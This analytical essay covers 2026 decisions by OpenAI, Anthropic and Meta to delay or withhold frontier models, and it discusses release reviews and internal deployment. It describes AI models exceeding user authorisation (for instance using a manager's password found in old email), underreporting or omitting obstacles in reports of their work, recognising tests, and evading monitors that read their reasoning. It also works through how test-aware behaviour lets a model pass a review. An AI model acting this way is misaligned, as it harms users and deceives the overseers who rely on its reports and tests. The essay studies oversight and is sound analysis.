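OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal for common industry standards in which OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies were making comparable ones. The complaint is plausible, but it also supports OpenAI's case for those standards.

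### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not report well enough on the work it had done. The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

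*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) uses a stronger term, "deceptive behavior", for what may be the same problem. People may disagree about whether an agent that doesn't disclose that it failed to finish part of a job is communicating poorly or being deceptive. The test results would show how often this happened and how much it mattered to users.

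Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. For example, if a shop asks an agent to update its online prices and the website rejects the agent's password, a lazy agent stops there, while one that is too persistent finds the manager's password in an old email and uses it. The shop wants the agent to try everything it has permission to try, then explain the problem and ask for help. According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding laziness, so it may have become more persistent partly by doing things it didn't have permission to do.

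A release standard like this can influence training long before anyone applies it. A team that expects safety reviewers to count unauthorised actions has a reason to penalise such actions during training. In August OpenAI was already changing what it rewarded, to make its models more honest about their actions and limits and less likely to exploit weaknesses in the software that grades their work. These changes came before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have caused them, though the same concerns may have motivated both.

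OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1. The release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to go public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay was substantial for such a competitive market, though seven weeks is a short time to change how a model behaves.

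According to OpenAI's test report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

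OpenAI may still have followed its own standard. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so GPT-6.2 could be worse than that model and still much better than GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had accepted a lower standard.

### When a model only gets better at the test

The pharmacy company could eliminate dangerous answers to its 400 test questions within an hour by making its assistant tell every pharmacist to ask a doctor, but the assistant would then be useless. An AI company can similarly make an agent respect its limits by training it to give up early. To prevent this, the company has to measure unfinished work as well as unauthorised actions, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

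Having two measures doesn't help if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 4 per cent of jobs, and the release standard allows 1 per cent. After further training, it stays within its authority whenever it thinks it is being tested and otherwise acts as before. It recognises 80 per cent of the tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real jobs for tests. It now exceeds its authority in 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per cent of test jobs, so it passes. In real use it still does so in 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per cent of jobs.

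OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, similar scores mean the company is losing ground. That suspicion seems reasonable, but a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would have, so the scores alone can't show whether the company is losing ground.

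OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks and saw it fail in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and gave users more control.

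A block probably made the product safer if the company learned something new about the model from it. The new tests will stay informative only if the training team doesn't train the model on all the failures found. A company that found 60 failures could give 30 to the training team and keep 30 for the reviewers. If the model improved on the first 30 but not on the others, it would have learned the examples without learning the general rule.

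If a team trains a model until a monitor stops flagging it, and then uses the same monitor to decide whether the model is ready, the team can't tell whether the model is well behaved or has learned to hide its reasoning. Reviewers need at least one monitor that wasn't used in training.

Even a good test gives the training team little reason to exceed the standard. Like the teams in Henry and Ottaviani's model, a training team with a deadline may stop working on a fault once its AI model passes. A company can reduce this problem by permitting fewer unauthorised actions with each new AI model. The stricter limit would also account for the greater damage a more capable agent can do with each unauthorised action.

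### Anthropic's delays, and one at Meta

Anthropic's first large delay of the year was over hacking risks. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it prepared to release Astra broadly but limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A partial release lets a reviewer guard against cyberattacks without blocking customers who only want help with tasks such as writing reports.

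When OpenAI paused its training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. By the end of August, the company had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

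Stopping a dangerous test is sensible, but it leaves reviewers without the result. If the launch date stays the same, the company may release a dangerous model as a result. A company that suspends a test for safety reasons should therefore hold any release that depends on it, or find a safer way to answer the same question.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before starting.

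Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. Amodei's essay also covers releases, but as a separate decision from the six-week delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

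These decisions rest on different kinds of evidence. Reviewers can measure the share of dangerous requests a classifier catches, so they can set a target and track progress towards it. It is harder to show that a company is ready to train a model that doesn't yet exist. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress". That leaves the decision to judgement, at a time when many people will be waiting to start.

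Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had already moved dozens of others, mainly from teams that train and run its models.

Transferring engineers from the training team to the review team may change relations between the teams more than a refusal would. Engineers who have trained models know where faults are likely to be and which explanations to distrust, and they may explain the reviewers' worries to their old colleagues better than an outsider could. But an engineer who expects to return to the training team in a couple of months may be reluctant to antagonize people there.

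Before Anthropic uses significant advances in its algorithms in training, it also plans to assess whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the results. A researcher who thinks of a cheaper training method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable might therefore not propose it, expecting a refusal. Dropping the idea would probably make the company safer, unless a little more work would have kept the reasoning readable and the method cheap.

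Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the example helped his argument. The delay is hard to compare with the other cases without knowing how long it lasted and which test results prompted it.

### Employees who want to stop earlier

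On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about what to do with their strongest unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the companies could fix the safety problems, while others wanted training to stop.

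The employees' main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to win rewards by getting round its restrictions, and that some internal models concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company directly addressed the fear about profits. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the report, so the debate had not led to a general halt.

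The report is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

The disagreement also shows that an office that only reviews releases does little for an employee who thinks a model should never exist, because the office first sees the model after training is over. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which could give that employee an earlier chance to object. Amodei has said that, rather than limits on computing power for AI research, he prefers a similar approach for the whole industry,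 in which new models have to wait for matching safeguards.

Some staff prefer a compromise. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions the option of offering the strongest systems only through specific business, scientific and mathematical applications. This resembles the trusted-tester arrangement for Astra, but it limits which tasks people can give the model as well as who can use it.

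### Who objected, and who decided

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case in this record to a launch stopped by safety staff, but the public facts are consistent with at least three explanations. The product team may have seen the results and withdrawn the model itself. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, and the chief executive may have agreed. Or the group may have been willing to release the model with extra safeguards, but the chief executive took a stricter view.

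In the first story, the team had already adopted the reviewers' standard, so a veto would hardly have mattered. In the second, an advisory review worked, at least once. In the third, the company relied on one cautious person, who may decide differently next time. Outsiders see the same result in all three, an unreleased model. OpenAI could show which story is true by publishing the dates when the researchers first raised their concerns, the advisory group made its recommendation, and the leaders decided.

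Cases in which a chief executive overruled the reviewers are harder to find, because the company has little reason to mention them if the model causes no visible harm. The public learned that Google's reviewers had objected to Bard only because people talked to a newspaper. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI explained it publicly afterward. Other models may have failed a review, or passed one over an objection, without anyone telling a reporter.

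Projects that teams drop early are even less well documented. None of the 2026 announcements includes a count of experiments that researchers gave up because they expected a refusal, or of faults that they fixed or ignored without telling a reviewer. OpenAI had a good opportunity to collect such figures during the August pause, when it had to examine its research jobs one by one. It could have recorded how many jobs teams abandoned instead of bringing them up to the new standard, and why.

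A lawsuit may produce some of this evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes far enough, the state may obtain internal messages and drafts, which could show who objected to a decision at the time. Those records would still cover the company's worst moments much better than its routine work.

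### A blocked release can leave the model in use

A veto on release stops customers from using a model, but employees may still use it. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system that it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, so there is no sign that it was avoiding a review. But a reviewer who could only block releases would have had no decision to make about Model 2.

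If a company lets only its employees use a model, it knows who the users are, can watch what they do and can switch the model off. A criminal would have to steal the model or get a job at the company to use it to plan a cyberattack. A veto on release therefore probably removes most of the risk of the misuse that OpenAI's and Anthropic's release safeguards are meant to prevent.

Holding back a public release offers much less protection against a model that acts against instructions, because the company can still use the model internally. OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the company's messages, its code and the systems it runs on. Few customers would give a model that much access, and a mistake inside the company could damage the safeguards.

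Blocking a release can move risk inside the company instead of reducing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose customers would give a model 10 million tasks a month, and one task in a million would lead to a serious unauthorised action. Employees give it 500,000 tasks a month, but their greater access raises the rate to ten in a million. If the company releases the model, it can expect ten incidents a month among customers and five among employees, for a total of 15. Vetoing the release reduces the total to five. But this frees the computers that would have served customers, and if employees use them to give the model three times as many tasks as before, the total returns to 15.

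None of these accounts includes figures showing whether companies use a model more internally after they block its release. They have a motive to do so, since a company that has paid to train a model and can't sell it will want some other return. Business Standard reports Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, so a stronger internal model could be very valuable even if the company never sold it.

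An unreleased model can also affect released ones. If staff use it to write training data or check other models' work, its faults may reach customers through a later model, even if that model passed every test. Anthropic is experimenting with a two-week delay before it uses a new frontier model to train others. The delay would give reviewers time to look for such faults, but two weeks may be too short to find faults that appear only in long tasks.

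Banning internal use altogether would be a mistake. OpenAI found the failures of its long-task model because some staff had started using it. If the company had gone straight from tests to release, customers would have found them instead. A small group of employees with limited permissions can find faults at much lower risk than a whole company with full access.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed a separate board to oversee internal use of AI models. Such a board could stop a company from treating a blocked release as permission to use the model freely in-house. The company could also count the model's internal tasks each month, before and after the release is blocked, and ask the board to review its use again if the number rises sharply.
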